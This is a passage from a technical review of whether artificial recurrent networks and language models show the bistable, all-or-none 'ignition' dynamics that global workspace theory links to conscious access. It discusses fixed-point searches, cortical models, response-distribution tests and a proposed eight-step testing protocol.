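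Fixed-point analysis can mislead for the BMRU. While the input is weak, the cell copies its old state exactly, so every value is a fixed point and the Jacobian is 1, as it would be along a line attractor. A state set to 0.7α would stay there. Only ±α occur in normal use, but they are not attractors by the usual definition, because nearby states don't return to them. De Geeter and colleagues first derived an update that pulls 0.7α back to α, then simplified it because the two versions agree whenever the state is already ±α.

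BMRUs are also hard to train. Overwriting the old state multiplies it by zero, so no gradient can pass back through that step. In *Improving the Performance and Learning Stability of Parallelizable RNNs*, Brandoit, Fyon and colleagues (2026) add a fraction ε of the old state to the new one at each overwrite. On images of digits read pixel by pixel, a single 32-cell layer reached about 30% accuracy with ε = 0 and 96% with ε = 1. On Pathfinder, a test of whether a line connects two dots, small networks of these cells exceeded 90% accuracy, while LRUs and minGRUs of the same size stayed at chance.

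With ε = 1, however, each update adds or subtracts α, so the cell can hold any whole multiple of α that it reaches, rather than only two states. A constant input above the threshold adds α at every step, so the state grows without limit and has no fixed point. The existing low-power hardware for BMRUs stores only two states per cell, so Brandoit and colleagues bring ε gradually to 0 during training, which leaves the finished network with ordinary BMRUs. They also designed an analogue circuit that runs the ε = 1 version directly, and tested it in simulation.

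## The argument from two stable states to ignition

A bistable memory cell is plainly not a global workspace, so two stable states in a network do not by themselves amount to ignition. Getting from one to the other takes an argument with four premises:

1. Ignition is an all-or-none transition to sustained activity.
2. The transition happens because two stable states coexist under the same input.
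3. A fixed-point search can find such states in an artificial network.
4. If the states lie in a part of the network whose contents reach the rest of it, the network has ignition-like dynamics.

If a search finds two stable states, a conclusion about ignition depends mostly on the last premise. If it finds only one, the conclusion depends on the other three premises, because ignition might have another cause or the search might have missed a state.

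### Whether access is all-or-none

People often miss a second target that appears shortly after a first, an effect known as the attentional blink. When experimenters kept the delay between the targets fixed, people's ratings fell into two clusters, as would be expected from an all-or-none transition (van Rooyen, 2026, *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*). Sergent and colleagues note that earlier formal tests for a bifurcation covered only vision. Most of those tests used abrupt stimuli, which might themselves cause some nonlinear responses. Sergent and colleagues' recordings extended the result to hearing.

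The 2026 experiment in which people's awareness of a scene became more graded while they did a demanding task counts against the theory. A defender of the theory can reply that each of a scene's many parts might ignite separately. Suppose a scene has ten parts, and each reaches awareness on half of the trials, independently of the others. People would then be aware of between three and seven parts on 89% of trials, so their overall awareness would look graded even though each part was all-or-none. This is possible, but it fits poorly with the usual definition of ignition, in which the active content excludes its competitors.

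If some access is graded, a system could hold its shared contents on a line attractor, where every level is stable. A search for bistability would then find no pair of separate stable states, even though the information reached every part of the system. A negative result is therefore evidence against ignition, but the system could still have another kind of access.

### The dynamic bifurcation in the cortical model

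The most detailed case for the second premise is the 40-area macaque model of Klatzmann and colleagues. They injected a current into the primary visual area for 50 milliseconds. Activity there rose roughly in proportion to the current and fell back soon after it ended. Prefrontal area 9/46d, which they used to decide whether the model had detected the stimulus, instead ended each trial either near its resting rate or at a high rate of around 40 Hz, and the high rate was the same for weak and strong stimuli.

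Klatzmann and colleagues call the mechanism a *dynamic bifurcation* because the stimulus temporarily removes the low state and the unstable state that acts as a threshold. A search of their reduced, single-area circuit should find both stable states with the stimulus off. With the stimulus on, it would find only the high state, which would wrongly suggest that the circuit has no switch. The second premise should therefore require the two states to coexist only under the background input present before and after the stimulus.

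Searching the full model would require more care. Each area has three firing rates and five synaptic variables, so the state has 320 variables even without the noise. The model can also include a weak, constant "vigilance" current into the upper three-quarters of the cortical hierarchy, and the ignited activity lasted until the trial ended or the modellers removed this current. An analyst who set every external current to zero might therefore find no high state.

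The model also shows why the time at which responses diverge is a poor guide to when the bifurcation occurs. The number of fixed points changes when the stimulus starts, at 0 milliseconds, and when it stops, at 50 milliseconds. The trials do not separate into two clusters until about 100 milliseconds, because small differences near the threshold take time to grow.

The model is good evidence that bistability can produce ignition. It is weaker evidence that the brain works this way, because Klatzmann and colleagues fitted the model to make area 9/46d bistable. They did not fit the spread of these dynamics to about 17 of the 40 areas, which resulted from the connections between areas. They accept that another mechanism for ignition would disprove their account.

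### Sudden, lasting responses without a second state

Ignition lasts a few hundred milliseconds, and the ghost of a vanished stable state can keep activity high for that long. When the single unit with w = 2 has its input held at −0.543, just outside the bistable range, only the low state exists, but activity still slows near x = 0.88, where the high state has left a ghost. Activity falls below zero after about 3 time constants if a pulse leaves it at 0.6, but after about 31 if the pulse takes it to 1.2. With a time constant of 10 milliseconds, these durations are 30 and 310 milliseconds, and an experimenter could easily take the longer response for ignition.

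*The signatures of conscious access and phenomenology* (2017) offers another candidate, a brain close to a critical point. In a critical network, each active unit activates one other on average, so activity neither dies out quickly nor grows rapidly. Suppose the number of units each one activates follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. Only about 2% of cascades that start from a single unit are still active after 100 rounds, but those have about 50 active units on average. The same small input usually fades but occasionally spreads widely, even though the network has no second stable state. However, the surviving cascades vary greatly in size, whereas the high state in the cortical model always has about the same level of activity.

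Fatigue raises a different problem. It ended the ignited state in Dehaene and Changeux's simulation, so the complete system may not have a stable ignited state. If the analyst holds fatigue constant, a second stable state can appear. This could be a false switch of the kind described earlier, but the method is legitimate if the analyst reports the results both with fatigue held constant and with it allowed to vary, and checks that fatigue changes much more slowly than the transition. The second state is stable only while the slow variables stay constant, but that may be all that ignition requires.

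The active pattern may not stay constant. Klatzmann and colleagues note that researchers have described the sustained activity of conscious perception both as a stable pattern and as a reliable sequence of patterns. Such a sequence might not pass through any fixed point, as in the feedforward chains that some networks use for memory.

Two stable states are therefore one of several explanations of ignition. A system with only one stable state could still produce a response that looks like ignition from the outside, and the theory does not clearly exclude it.

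### What the search has to find

Even if ignition depends on bistability, looking for one low state and one high state may be too simple. Dehaene and Changeux's network could ignite into any of many coherent states, so a search that found two stable states might have found two ignited states with different contents and missed the resting state. The network also began to oscillate spontaneously once an arousal signal crossed a precise threshold. An ignited state could therefore be a cycle, which an ordinary fixed-point search cannot find.

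A search that finds only one stable state also leaves open whether there are others, unless the architecture allows a proof.

### The triviality objection

The most serious objection is to the fourth premise. A network trained to store one bit is bistable, and its output may depend entirely on that bit, yet nobody calls this ignition. Bistability isn't specific to such networks either, since a light switch is also bistable.

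A little arithmetic shows how much force the objection has. *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, a commentary on tests for AI consciousness, uses the standard rule for updating on evidence. Applied to the question of whether a network has a workspace, the rule is

new odds = old odds × P(two states | workspace) / P(two states | no workspace)

If 90% of memory networks without a workspace have a second stable state, roughly the share suggested by the large study of three-bit memories, the fraction on the right is at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the network had a workspace should raise that estimate to at most about 11% after finding a second stable state. The test needs to look for something that memory networks without a workspace usually lack.

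An obvious candidate is breadth, since ignition changes activity in many parts at once. But counting the parts that change is not enough. Compare two networks of ten units:

- In the *private switch*, one unit excites itself with weight 2, and the other nine only read from it: dy/dt = −y + 2 tanh(x).
- In the *shared switch*, every unit receives the same total from all ten: dx_i/dt = −x_i + 0.2 Σ_j tanh(x_j).

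Both networks have two stable states, one with all ten units at −1.915 and the other with all ten at 1.915. To tell the networks apart, the analyst can hold some units at the low value and check whether the high state survives in the rest. In the private switch, holding the nine readers low doesn't affect the self-exciting unit's high state, but holding the self-exciting unit low eliminates the high state in the readers. In the shared switch, the other units can stay high if any one unit is held low, though their activity falls to about 1.40. If any two are held low, the high state disappears.

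The shared switch is much closer to the theory. Sergent and colleagues attribute the bifurcation to reciprocal coupling within the global network, so ignition should depend on many parts sustaining one another's activity. But it should not require every part. In the most realistic setting of the cortical model, activity persisted only in the association areas, while the sensory areas returned to rest.

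The shared switch is still only a one-bit memory. *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* offers a stricter criterion, that during ignition the shared part should rapidly become better at carrying influence between specialised parts, including pairs with no direct route between them, regardless of its level of activity. The shared switch fails this test because its two states are mirror images and transmit small disturbances equally well. Another possible check, based on Dehaene and Changeux's simulation, is whether one state can block the processing of new stimuli. The ignited state in that simulation could do so, but a simple memory usually has no such effect on the rest of a network.

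A system can also hold lasting, widely available contents without an ignition mechanism. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, built agents whose workspace had four memory slots, each holding 16 numbers. Measures of access changed little while at least one slot was available, and collapsed when Phua switched off all four. Phua calls this "ignition-analogous" only loosely, because the jump comes from changing the design, not from a stimulus that crosses a threshold. New contents go into the first empty slot without competing for it. Once all the slots are full, each new item overwrites the first slot, so the other three keep what they hold.

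These extra conditions answer the triviality objection, but they make bistability only one part of the evidence. Most of the evidence now comes from how the parts of the network interact.

### Access or a trained report

A bistable stage may also be part of the mechanism that produces the network's report. If training penalises any answer between "seen" and "not seen", the network may develop a switch just before its output. Information about the stimulus might already have been available to the whole network in graded form, or it might only ever be available to the output.

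Experiments on people have the same difficulty, because activity that accompanies a report may come from preparing to respond. Sergent and colleagues recorded a frontoparietal bifurcation that remained when listeners made no report, but Klatzmann and colleagues point out that the activity in premotor areas disappeared.

An artificial network allows three comparable checks. The analyst can hold the report units constant and see whether the second state survives. The developer can train another copy to give a graded answer or to use the stimulus for a different purpose. If the model receives its own output as input, the analyst should cut that loop, because the word "seen" in that output could be enough to keep the model giving the same answer.

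None of these checks is decisive. Holding the report units constant may disrupt a real workspace that depends on them, and a copy trained differently may develop a different mechanism. The most convincing result would be a high state that persists without the report and whose content improves performance on tasks other than the one that trained the report.

### Ignition in the indicator lists

The best-known lists of indicators for consciousness in AI come from Butlin, Long and colleagues. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy*, their 2023 report derived 14 indicators from several scientific theories. Four come from global workspace theory:

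- specialised modules that can work in parallel
- a workspace of limited capacity, with selective attention controlling what enters it
- broadcast of the workspace's contents to all modules
- attention that depends on the system's current state, so that the workspace can consult modules in turn

None of the four mentions ignition or bistability. The report describes ignition in the brain as a step function and notes that the attention mechanism in language models has nothing similar, because it weights its inputs by degrees. But it leaves open how closely an artificial system must resemble the brain's ignition. Broadcast requires feedback to the input modules, which repeated use of the same layers is enough to provide.

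*Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), the follow-up by Butlin and colleagues, presents a general method in which indicators inform an assessor's estimate of how likely a system is to be conscious. Ignition could therefore count as additional evidence without being a requirement. A network could have all four workspace properties on the 2023 list with only one stable state, and having two doesn't guarantee any of them.

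Writers disagree about whether ignition belongs on a list of requirements for a workspace. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) argues that a workspace does not plausibly need ignition's particular nonlinear pattern of activity. *Beyond mimicry*, a framework for evaluating intelligence in artificial systems, includes ignition dynamics among its requirements for implementing a workspace. *The Ignition Index* lists recurrent activity that amplifies itself above a threshold, along with a shared medium, competition and limited capacity.

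The disagreement is partly about what the workspace is for. If it only has to share information, ignition may just be the brain's way of doing that. If it has to settle on one content at a time, something close to a switch is more plausible, although strong competition can make one content dominate without creating a second stable state.

How well any such marker transfers from people to machines is also uncertain. The Transmitter's *Babies, bees and bots* discusses the "global effect", a brain response that researchers use as a marker of consciousness in people, and concludes that finding it in an AI system would be little or no evidence of consciousness. A test for ignition-like *dynamics* has a more modest aim and is easier to check, because researchers can build networks with private switches, shared switches and ghosts, and count how often the test confuses them. They cannot check a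 test for consciousness this way, because nobody has a set of artificial systems known to be conscious or not.

### A protocol for testing a network

The protocol below is a synthesis of these arguments and does not come from any one study.

1. **Choose the full state.** Include everything that the network carries from one step to the next, and list any variables that change slowly. Record the constant background signals and whether the output feeds back into the input. Turn off any noise.

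2. **Hold the input at graded strengths.** Start with no stimulus and go well above the level at which the network reliably detects it. The setting without a stimulus is essential, as the cortical model shows.

3. **Search at each strength.** Start from states saved on detected and missed trials, and from states far from both. Look for cycles as well as fixed points, and check doubtful points with a stricter tolerance or a much longer run.

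4. **Follow the branches up and down.** A branch is the path that a fixed point traces as the input changes. Raise the input in small steps, starting each search from the stable state at the previous step, then lower it in the same way. Record where each branch ends. Letting the network settle at every step separates true hysteresis from lag.

5. **Push the state across the saddle.** Use one push that falls just short of the boundary and one that just crosses it, and confirm that they lead to different states. Then check that a real stimulus can also carry the network across, since an artificial push may reach states that no input can produce.

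6. **Remove the input.** Run the network for many times the length of a trial. In a bistable network, the high state should last, and its level should not depend on the strength of the stimulus that triggered it. If it fades, hold the slow variables constant, search again and report the two results separately.

7. **Count how many parts change.** Define the parts before the test, for example as modules or layers, so that the analyst cannot choose a division that favours one answer. Then hold each part, and small groups of parts, at their low-state values to find out which ones the high state needs. Repeat the test with the report units held constant. Finally, check whether the high state carries the content of the stimulus, improves communication between parts and blocks a competing stimulus.

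8. **Compare with an untrained copy.** Run the same steps on several copies with random starting weights. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* illustrates the need for this: the image classifier it studies already had attracting dynamics before training. A second state in the untrained copies would be just as real, but it would not show that the network had learned to use one.

The results would count as follows:

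| Result | Bearing on ignition-like dynamics |
|---|---|
| Two stable states without a stimulus; a stimulus can trigger the high one, which lasts, carries content and depends on many parts besides the report units | For, and stronger if untrained copies lack it |
| Proof of a single attractor at every strength, and a graded response that fades when the stimulus ends | Against |
| Two stable states that depend on one small part or on the report units | Neither: a memory or a report threshold would explain them |
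| Only one stable state found, without a proof that there are no others | Neither, though a wide search makes a second state less likely |
| A sudden, widespread response that eventually fades | Neither: it could be a ghost, a critical cascade or ignition limited by fatigue |
| The same two states before and after training | Neither, until tests show that the trained network uses them |

Even the clearest positive result would concern only one aspect of a workspace. *Sentient AI in robots and agents* recommends that assessors not treat any single indicator as sufficient, or the absence of one disputed indicator as decisive, and ignition is certainly disputed. The protocol also leaves one choice to judgement, namely how many parts must be involved before the change counts as global. The figure of 17 areas out of 40 comes from a single model of one species and should not be used as a threshold.

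No published study appears to have run all eight steps on one network. Klatzmann and colleagues varied the stimulus, removed it and counted the areas that stayed active, but they analysed fixed points only in the reduced circuit. Sussillo and Barak searched their memory network for fixed points and pushed its state past a saddle, but the network had no separate modules for information to spread between. Jensen and colleagues removed the push from their planning network and saw the original plan return, but they did not search for all the network's stable states. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* compares a trained model with its untrained starting point, but it establishes only that the fixed point is locally unique, so another could exist further away.

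## Tests of ignition that use responses alone

The methods so far require access to a network's internal state, and most also require its weights. An alternative is to look only at responses. The experimenter presents stimuli of several strengths many times, reduces each response to a single number, and examines how the numbers are distributed. If the responses to a stimulus near threshold fall into a weak group and a strong group, the system looks all-or-none. Brain researchers have little choice but to work this way, and the method also suits an assessor who can query an AI system but cannot restart it from a chosen state.

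These tests address the first of the four premises, that ignition is all-or-none. They are weak evidence for the second, that two stable states coexist, because a system with one stable state can also produce two groups of responses, as the steep unit with two-peaked output does. A histogram with one peak also does not rule out two stable states, because two equally common states with Gaussian noise produce a single peak unless they are more than two standard deviations apart.

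### Variability near the threshold of hearing

In the vowel experiment described earlier, Sergent and colleagues tested twenty people at five levels of loudness relative to the noise, and also with the noise alone. Each level had 160 trials per session. In the active session, participants identified the vowel and rated how audible it was. In the passive session, they heard the same sounds but did unrelated tasks.

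To get one number per trial, the researchers trained a classifier for each participant and each moment after the sound. Each classifier used the signals from all 64 electrodes to distinguish the loudest vowels from noise alone. The researchers then applied the classifiers to every trial and used the distance from the decision boundary to measure the strength of the response.

Since averages cannot separate graded from two-state responses, Sergent and colleagues looked at how much the responses varied from trial to trial. Suppose that the low state has a mean of 0, the high state has a mean of 3, both have a standard deviation of 1, and a sound triggers the high state with probability p. The variance across trials is

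1 + 9p(1 − p)

If a sound triggers the high state with probability p, the standard deviation of the response is about 1.2 when p is 0.05 or 0.95, and 1.8 when p is 0.5. The responses of a two-state system should therefore vary most near the threshold, where the same sound triggers the high state on about half of the trials.

In the recordings, variability stayed flat or rose slightly with loudness until about 200 milliseconds after the sound. Later it peaked at the middle loudness levels. The audibility ratings also varied most near threshold, where they formed two clusters.

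Sergent and colleagues then fitted three models to the single trials in successive windows of 30 milliseconds. In the null model, the sound had no effect. In the graded model, the response had one state whose average rose along an S-shaped curve. The third model had two states. The team fitted each model to part of the data, tested it on the rest, and estimated the probability that it was the best model for more listeners than either of the others. The graded model was the most probable until about 250 milliseconds. The two-state model then had a probability above 95% for most of the period up to 700 milliseconds, after which the graded model seemed to be the most probable again.

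The fitted two-state model also predicted which sounds participants would report hearing, although the researchers had not used the reports to fit it. In the passive session, it predicted whether they would say the sound was on their mind when a question appeared at random.

### How strong the evidence for two states is

The graded model was at a disadvantage because, as van Rooyen points out, it ties the spread of the responses to their average in a way that rules out a peak in variability at a middle level. Only the two-state model could fit such a peak. But a graded system can produce one if its threshold drifts from trial to trial, for example with attention, because a small shift of a steep curve changes the response a lot near the threshold and hardly at all far from it.

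Van Rooyen repeated the analysis on the published recordings and reproduced the broad sequence of models over time, but the advantage of the two-state model was small. Between 435 and 495 milliseconds, the two-state model predicted new trials better than the graded model in 12 to 14 of the 20 participants. Its average advantage was 0.0025 to 0.003 nats per trial, meaning it assigned each trial about 0.3% more probability. Removing the null model from the comparison lowered the two-state model's probability in this period from about 0.999 to between 0.81 and 0.86.

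Differences in timing could explain some of this advantage. If the response arrives earlier on some trials than on others, a measurement at a fixed moment falls near the peak of some responses but not others, so the measurements vary more even if every response is graded. Van Rooyen therefore let the timing and size of the response vary from trial to trial in both models. The two-state model kept an advantage of 0.0046 nats per trial, but the 95% interval ran from −0.0003 to 0.0094. This comparison had also failed two of its advance checks on simulated data, so van Rooyen does not use it to decide between the models.

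The passive session matters most for the claim that the two states do not come from the act of reporting. Sergent and colleagues inferred two states in that session from the peak in variability, its correlation with the active session and the questions about what was on people's minds. When van Rooyen ran the three-model comparison on the passive session, the graded model ranked first in every window from 225 to 645 milliseconds, but no window passed the correction for multiple tests. The two states in the active session may have come from deciding what to report. Alternatively, people who were not attending to the sounds may rarely have become aware of them, in which case the passive session provides little evidence about access.

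The study by Sergent and colleagues is still good evidence that late brain responses differ in kind from early ones, but it is weaker evidence for two discrete states because the main comparison did not include a graded model with a drifting threshold.

### Moving the test to a language model

Sergent and colleagues suggest that their models might work for any stimulus, task or population. Van Rooyen applied the test to a language model.

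A language model with fixed weights computes the same internal activity every time it reads the same text, so it cannot show the variation the theory predicts, in which an identical stimulus sometimes causes ignition and sometimes does not. Van Rooyen's design therefore varies the text. Each text has eight slots for short clauses. Between zero and eight of them contain clues about an unnamed concept, such as an animal, and the rest contain clauses about other concepts. The number of clues corresponds to the loudness of a sound. The response on each trial is the output of a classifier at one layer, trained to distinguish texts with eight clues from texts with none.

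A two-state result would therefore mean something different in the language model than in people. Two groups of responses to the same sound suggest that a person's brain can end up in either of two states after hearing it. The model's two groups would come from different texts, so they would show only that its response changes abruptly with the text, and a steep function with one output for each input could produce such a change.

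Van Rooyen tested the method on simulated classifier outputs, for which the right answer was known. Each dataset had 64 concepts with 168 trials per concept. Twelve graded settings had 1,000 datasets each, all generated without a second state. Applying the two models from the human study unchanged produced a two-state verdict on 989 of these 12,000 datasets. Nearly all of these errors came from two settings in which the concepts differed greatly. In the setting where the concepts' thresholds varied most, the verdict was wrong in 651 of 1,000 datasets and inconclusive in the rest.

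### How varying thresholds mimic two states

Suppose that the response to every concept follows the same smooth curve,

response = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(k − k₀)))

where k is the number of clues and k₀ is the number at which the response reaches one half. If k₀ is 3 for every concept, then every response to three clues is 0.5. Now let k₀ vary between concepts, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. With three clues, about 29% of the concepts give a response below 0.1, and another 29% give one above 0.9. Only 4% fall between 0.45 and 0.55. A histogram of all the responses has two tall peaks, although no concept has two states.

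The remedy is to look at each concept separately. If the system has two states, the same concept should sometimes give a weak response and sometimes a strong one with the same number of clues. If only the thresholds differ, each concept stays in either the weak or the strong group. Van Rooyen's adapted test uses this difference. It includes graded models in which each concept can have its own threshold or amount of noise, and it analyzes all the trials for a concept together.

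The table shows some of the results, and each row is based on 1,000 datasets. The last column gives the share of the adapted test's 95% intervals that contained the average result for that setting. That share should be close to 95%.

| Graded data | Unchanged models: two states | Unchanged models: inconclusive | Adapted test: two states | Intervals containing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts all alike | 0 | 0 | 0 | 94% |
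| Thresholds vary (standard deviation 1 clue) | 0 | 25 | 0 | 93% |
| Thresholds vary (standard deviation 2 clues) | 651 | 349 | 0 | 89% |
| Noise varies moderately between concepts | 1 | 153 | 0 | 78% |
| Noise varies greatly between concepts | 337 | 586 | 0 | 22% |

The adapted test did not falsely report two states in any of the 12,000 datasets, and it detected 599 of the 600 datasets that did have two states. Two common alternatives were less accurate on the same data. The dip test, which checks whether a distribution has more than one peak, made no false detections but found only 18 of the 600. A comparison of one Gaussian with a mixture of two found 412, but it also reported two states in 5,577 of the graded datasets.

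The adapted test is not ready for use, however. Its intervals were too narrow at six of the twelve settings, where fewer than 90% of them contained the average, so it overstates how certain its results are. The simulated cases were also fairly easy. The graded data came from models the test already included, and no result came close to the line between the two verdicts. None of the models allows a single concept's threshold to vary from trial to trial, although the threshold could well vary because some clues are more informative than others. Such variation could still produce false two-state verdicts.

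So far van Rooyen has run the test only once on a real language model, with sixteen concepts at one layer. The result was a graded response, but van Rooyen treats this as a check that the software works, not as evidence about the model.

The problem of varying thresholds also affects the all-or-none transitions that Gurnee and colleagues found across the layers of a current model. They blended the input representations of two country names in different proportions. In early layers, the decoded content changed smoothly with the proportion, but from the middle layers on it switched sharply from one country to the other. The switching point differed between pairs of countries, so Gurnee and colleagues measured the proportion relative to each prompt's threshold. Van Rooyen still advises caution about their histogram, which pools different prompts. This objection does not apply to a sharp switch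 within a single prompt, which shows a steep response but not necessarily a second stable state.

### Steepness across layers

*The Ignition Index* scores a language model by how abruptly information appears across its layers. Its author, Saman Rahbar, trained a simple classifier, called a probe, at every layer to read off a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. The accuracy of the probes usually rises with depth, and Rahbar fitted an S-shaped curve to it:

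accuracy(ℓ) = a + (b − a) / (1 + e^(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

Here ℓ is the layer, a and b are the lowest and highest accuracy, and ℓ₀ is the midpoint of the rise. The index is the slope β. The middle 80% of the rise takes 4.39/β layers, so a large β means an abrupt transition.

Rahbar measured twelve models on seven tasks, masking words to degrade the inputs to different extents. Most of the models date from 2019 to 2024, and the largest has about 9 billion parameters. The average slope was 130.0 for ordinary feedforward transformers and 68.7 for Mamba, a state-space model without attention. Huginn, a looped model, had a slope of 111.0 along its depth and 234.8 across repetitions of its looped block.

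As a control, Rahbar shuffled the labels so that the probes had nothing real to learn. The average slope fell from 113.1 to 11.8 in the eleven models tested. This shows that the rise in accuracy reflects information about the input, but not that the rise is all-or-none, because a gradual rise would also disappear with shuffled labels.

The predictions that Rahbar set out beforehand mostly failed:

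- Larger models in a family should have had steeper transitions, but the slope peaked at a middle size or fell.
- Clearer inputs should have given steeper transitions, but several models had their highest slopes when many or all of the content words were masked.
- The slope should have jumped during training when a well-known attention mechanism forms, at around step 2,000. In one model it jumped at step 256, and the other had no clear jump.
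- Huginn should have scored highest and Mamba lowest. Mamba did have the lowest average, but Huginn scored below the ordinary transformers until Rahbar measured it across repetitions.

Another problem is that the index measures how average accuracy changes from layer to layer, whereas the theory's prediction concerns how responses to one stimulus strength vary from trial to trial. If a probe is 75% accurate at some layer, the information might be fully present for half of the sentences and absent for the rest, or weakly present for all of them, and the index cannot distinguish these cases. A similar problem appeared in van Rooyen's simulations, where the steepness of the average response ranged from 0.68 to 1.67 for graded data, which includes the entire range for two-state data (1.36 to 1.61).

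The values are also too large for the data to support. A slope of 130 implies a transition only 0.034 layers wide, but a 24-layer model provides only one measurement per layer. Suppose accuracy is 50% up to layer 11 and 90% from layer 12. Curves with β = 20 and β = 300 both fit these points to within 0.002 percentage points, while the sampling error of a probe tested on 2,000 sentences is about one percentage point. If depth is measured as a fraction of the network, as in some of Rahbar's graphs, the transition is about 0.8 layers wide, still less than the one-layer gap between measurements.

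Of the fits, 23% reached the maximum slope Rahbar allowed, 300. These fits account for more than half of the feedforward transformers' average slope of 130.0, so a maximum of 1,000 would have raised that average to about 300. Most of them came from heavily masked inputs, where the probes were close to guessing. Rahbar points out that transformers still have a steeper average slope than Mamba when these fits are left out (77.2 versus 36.4). But a slope of 77.2 is far too steep to measure with one point per layer.

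The comparison with Mamba also uses only two Mamba models. Rahbar gets a p-value below 10⁻¹³ by treating each fit as a separate observation, although many fits come from the same model. If each model counts once, the two Mamba models rank second and fourth lowest among eleven, and two models picked at random would rank that low or lower about 11% of the time. The Mamba models' individual averages, 111.5 and 78.9, are also both higher than the 68.7 given for the two together, so the two sets of figures must cover different fits.

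The high score for Huginn has a simple alternative explanation. Consider a system that starts at zero and repeats the step

h(t+1) = 0.1h(t) + u

A system can have exactly one stable state for each input u and cover 90% of the distance to that state in the first step. A probe that reads the sign of u would then go from guessing to perfect accuracy in one repetition. A steep rise across repetitions can therefore come from fast settling without bistability, and distinguishing the two requires examining Huginn's internal dynamics.

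### Removing the workspace

Phua's agents had a four-slot workspace. They moved around a small grid world, saw two cues, and had to report both after a delay. Cue information could reach the rest of the agent only through the workspace. Phua then reduced the number of working slots.

The sudden collapse mentioned earlier concerns one measure, which is how well a decoder can read the stimulus from the agent's internal activity while the agent cannot report it. Its score, relative to a decoder trained on shuffled labels, stayed at about 0.51 with one, two, three or four slots and fell to −0.12 with none. Phua tested this on five trained agents. Other measures had already fallen when half of the slots were gone:

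| Measure | Four slots | Two slots | No slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with both cues reported correctly | 99.5% | 28.1% | 0% |
| Sharpest rise in workspace activity | about 0.15 | about 0.06 | 0 |

An index of how broadly the slots shared information also fell, from 0.66 with four slots to 0.03 with two.

Decoding did not improve beyond one slot because the decoder only had to tell two stimuli apart, and a single slot of 16 numbers can easily hold that much. Shuffled labels give about 0.5 on a scale that ends at 1, so even a perfect decoder would score only about 0.5 above them. The score already reached that limit with one slot. With no slots, decoding had to fail because the cues had no route into the rest of the agent.

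Phua removed part of the system and kept the stimulus the same, so this collapse is not a stimulus threshold. An agent could pass on the strength of a cue in graded form through any number of slots and still lose it completely when the last slot is removed.

To look for a threshold in these agents, an experimenter would keep all four slots working and vary the strength of the cue. The experimenter would then fix the strength near the weakest cue that the agent can report, run many trials with noise added, and check whether the workspace activity fell into two groups. If it did, the experimenter could save one state from each group and start the direct test of bistability from those two states.

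## What has been found inside current recurrent AI systems

Several recent AI models repeatedly update an internal state while their input, such as an image, a puzzle or a prompt, stays fixed. Fixed-point analysis suits these models, and researchers have applied it to image classifiers, puzzle solvers and language models. Most wanted to explain why a model succeeds, fails or takes a long time, so their experiments cover only some of the steps needed to test for ignition.

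### The Continuous Thought Machine

The Continuous Thought Machine classifies an image in 50 steps, called ticks. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* analyses the official 4,096-neuron version for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At each tick, the model attends to part of the image, updates its neurons and adds the result to a memory, a running average of how strongly pairs of neurons are active together. The model reads its answer from this memory.

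Thomas Hannagan froze the image features, the memory and each neuron's recent history at a chosen tick, then repeatedly updated the neurons' activity. In 3,055 of 3,072 cases, taken from 256 images, the activity converged to a fixed point. The spectral radius (the largest magnitude among the Jacobian's eigenvalues) had a median of 0.15 and never exceeded 0.95, so all of these points are attractors. In the other 17 cases, the activity had not settled after 200 steps, which would also happen if it were in a repeating cycle.

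Hannagan then searched for second basins, using 64 images at three ticks each. The restarts began from random states and from states from other images, and all 3,456 reached the original fixed point. This is good evidence that large second basins are uncommon. The evidence is weaker for any single image, because each frozen system received only 18 restarts. Even when all 18 reach the original fixed point, a second basin could still hold up to 15% of such starts (at 95% confidence).

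This stability was present even without training. An untrained model had a median spectral radius of 0.05, and a model with trained image features but an untrained recurrent part had 0.24. The architecture seems to produce attracting dynamics by itself, so the lack of a second state is weak evidence about what the model learned.

The bigger problem is that the frozen memory is part of the model's state. Freezing it could hide a switch, just as holding one unit constant did in the earlier example of two units that excite each other. Nothing indicates that the Continuous Thought Machine has a switch of this kind, but the frozen analysis could not detect one.

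The memory also matters more for the answer than the activity that Hannagan analysed. When Hannagan held the activity constant from tick 4 and let the memory keep accumulating it, accuracy at the last tick fell from 73% to 28%. The answer depends on the whole path of states, so the variable searched in the frozen system does not determine the answer by itself.

A better test would alter the memory partway through a run, restore the normal update and check whether the model returns to its original answer. A lasting difference would not necessarily mean there is a second attractor, because the memory is close to a plain average over all ticks so far. The first 10 ticks still supply a fifth of it at tick 50, so an early change can last until the end.

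Hannagan used ordinary images and did not vary the strength of the stimulus. The model starts every image from the same learned state, so it cannot respond to the same image differently on different trials. An experimenter could fade an image in from a blank in small steps and look for a sudden change in the response, which would at least show whether the response is graded. The results so far count against a switch in the neurons' activity when the memory is held fixed, but they do not test the full model.

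### Puzzle solvers that linger near wrong answers

Researchers can decode a candidate answer from a looped reasoning model after every loop. *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (Lai, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied how the starting state affects four such models on Sudoku, mazes, arithmetic and visual puzzles.

For each puzzle they chose a random two-dimensional slice through the space of starting states:

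z(a, b) = z₀ + a u + b v

Here z₀ is a random state, and u and v are random perpendicular directions. They ran the model from each point of a 200 × 200 grid on this slice and counted the loops before the decoded answer stopped changing. On easy puzzles, neighbouring points took similar numbers of loops. On hard ones, the map of loop counts was a fractal, with fast and slow regions interleaved at ever finer scales.

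Lai and colleagues measured this with *basin entropy*. They divided each map into small boxes and calculated −Σ p ln p for each box, where p is the share of its points with a given settling time. A box in which every point has the same settling time scores 0, and one split evenly between two times scores 0.69. The average over all boxes rose with the number of loops a puzzle needed.

They also estimated how the share of neighbouring points with different settling times shrinks as the points get closer together. If the share at distance ε is proportional to ε^α, a smooth boundary has α = 1, so halving the distance halves the share. With α = 0.1, points would have to be about 1,000 times closer to halve it. In some of the models the pattern became simpler when magnified, so it was not fractal at every scale.

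The colours on these maps represent settling times, not attractors, so the word "basin" can mislead. Two neighbouring starting points can take very different times to settle and still reach the same answer.

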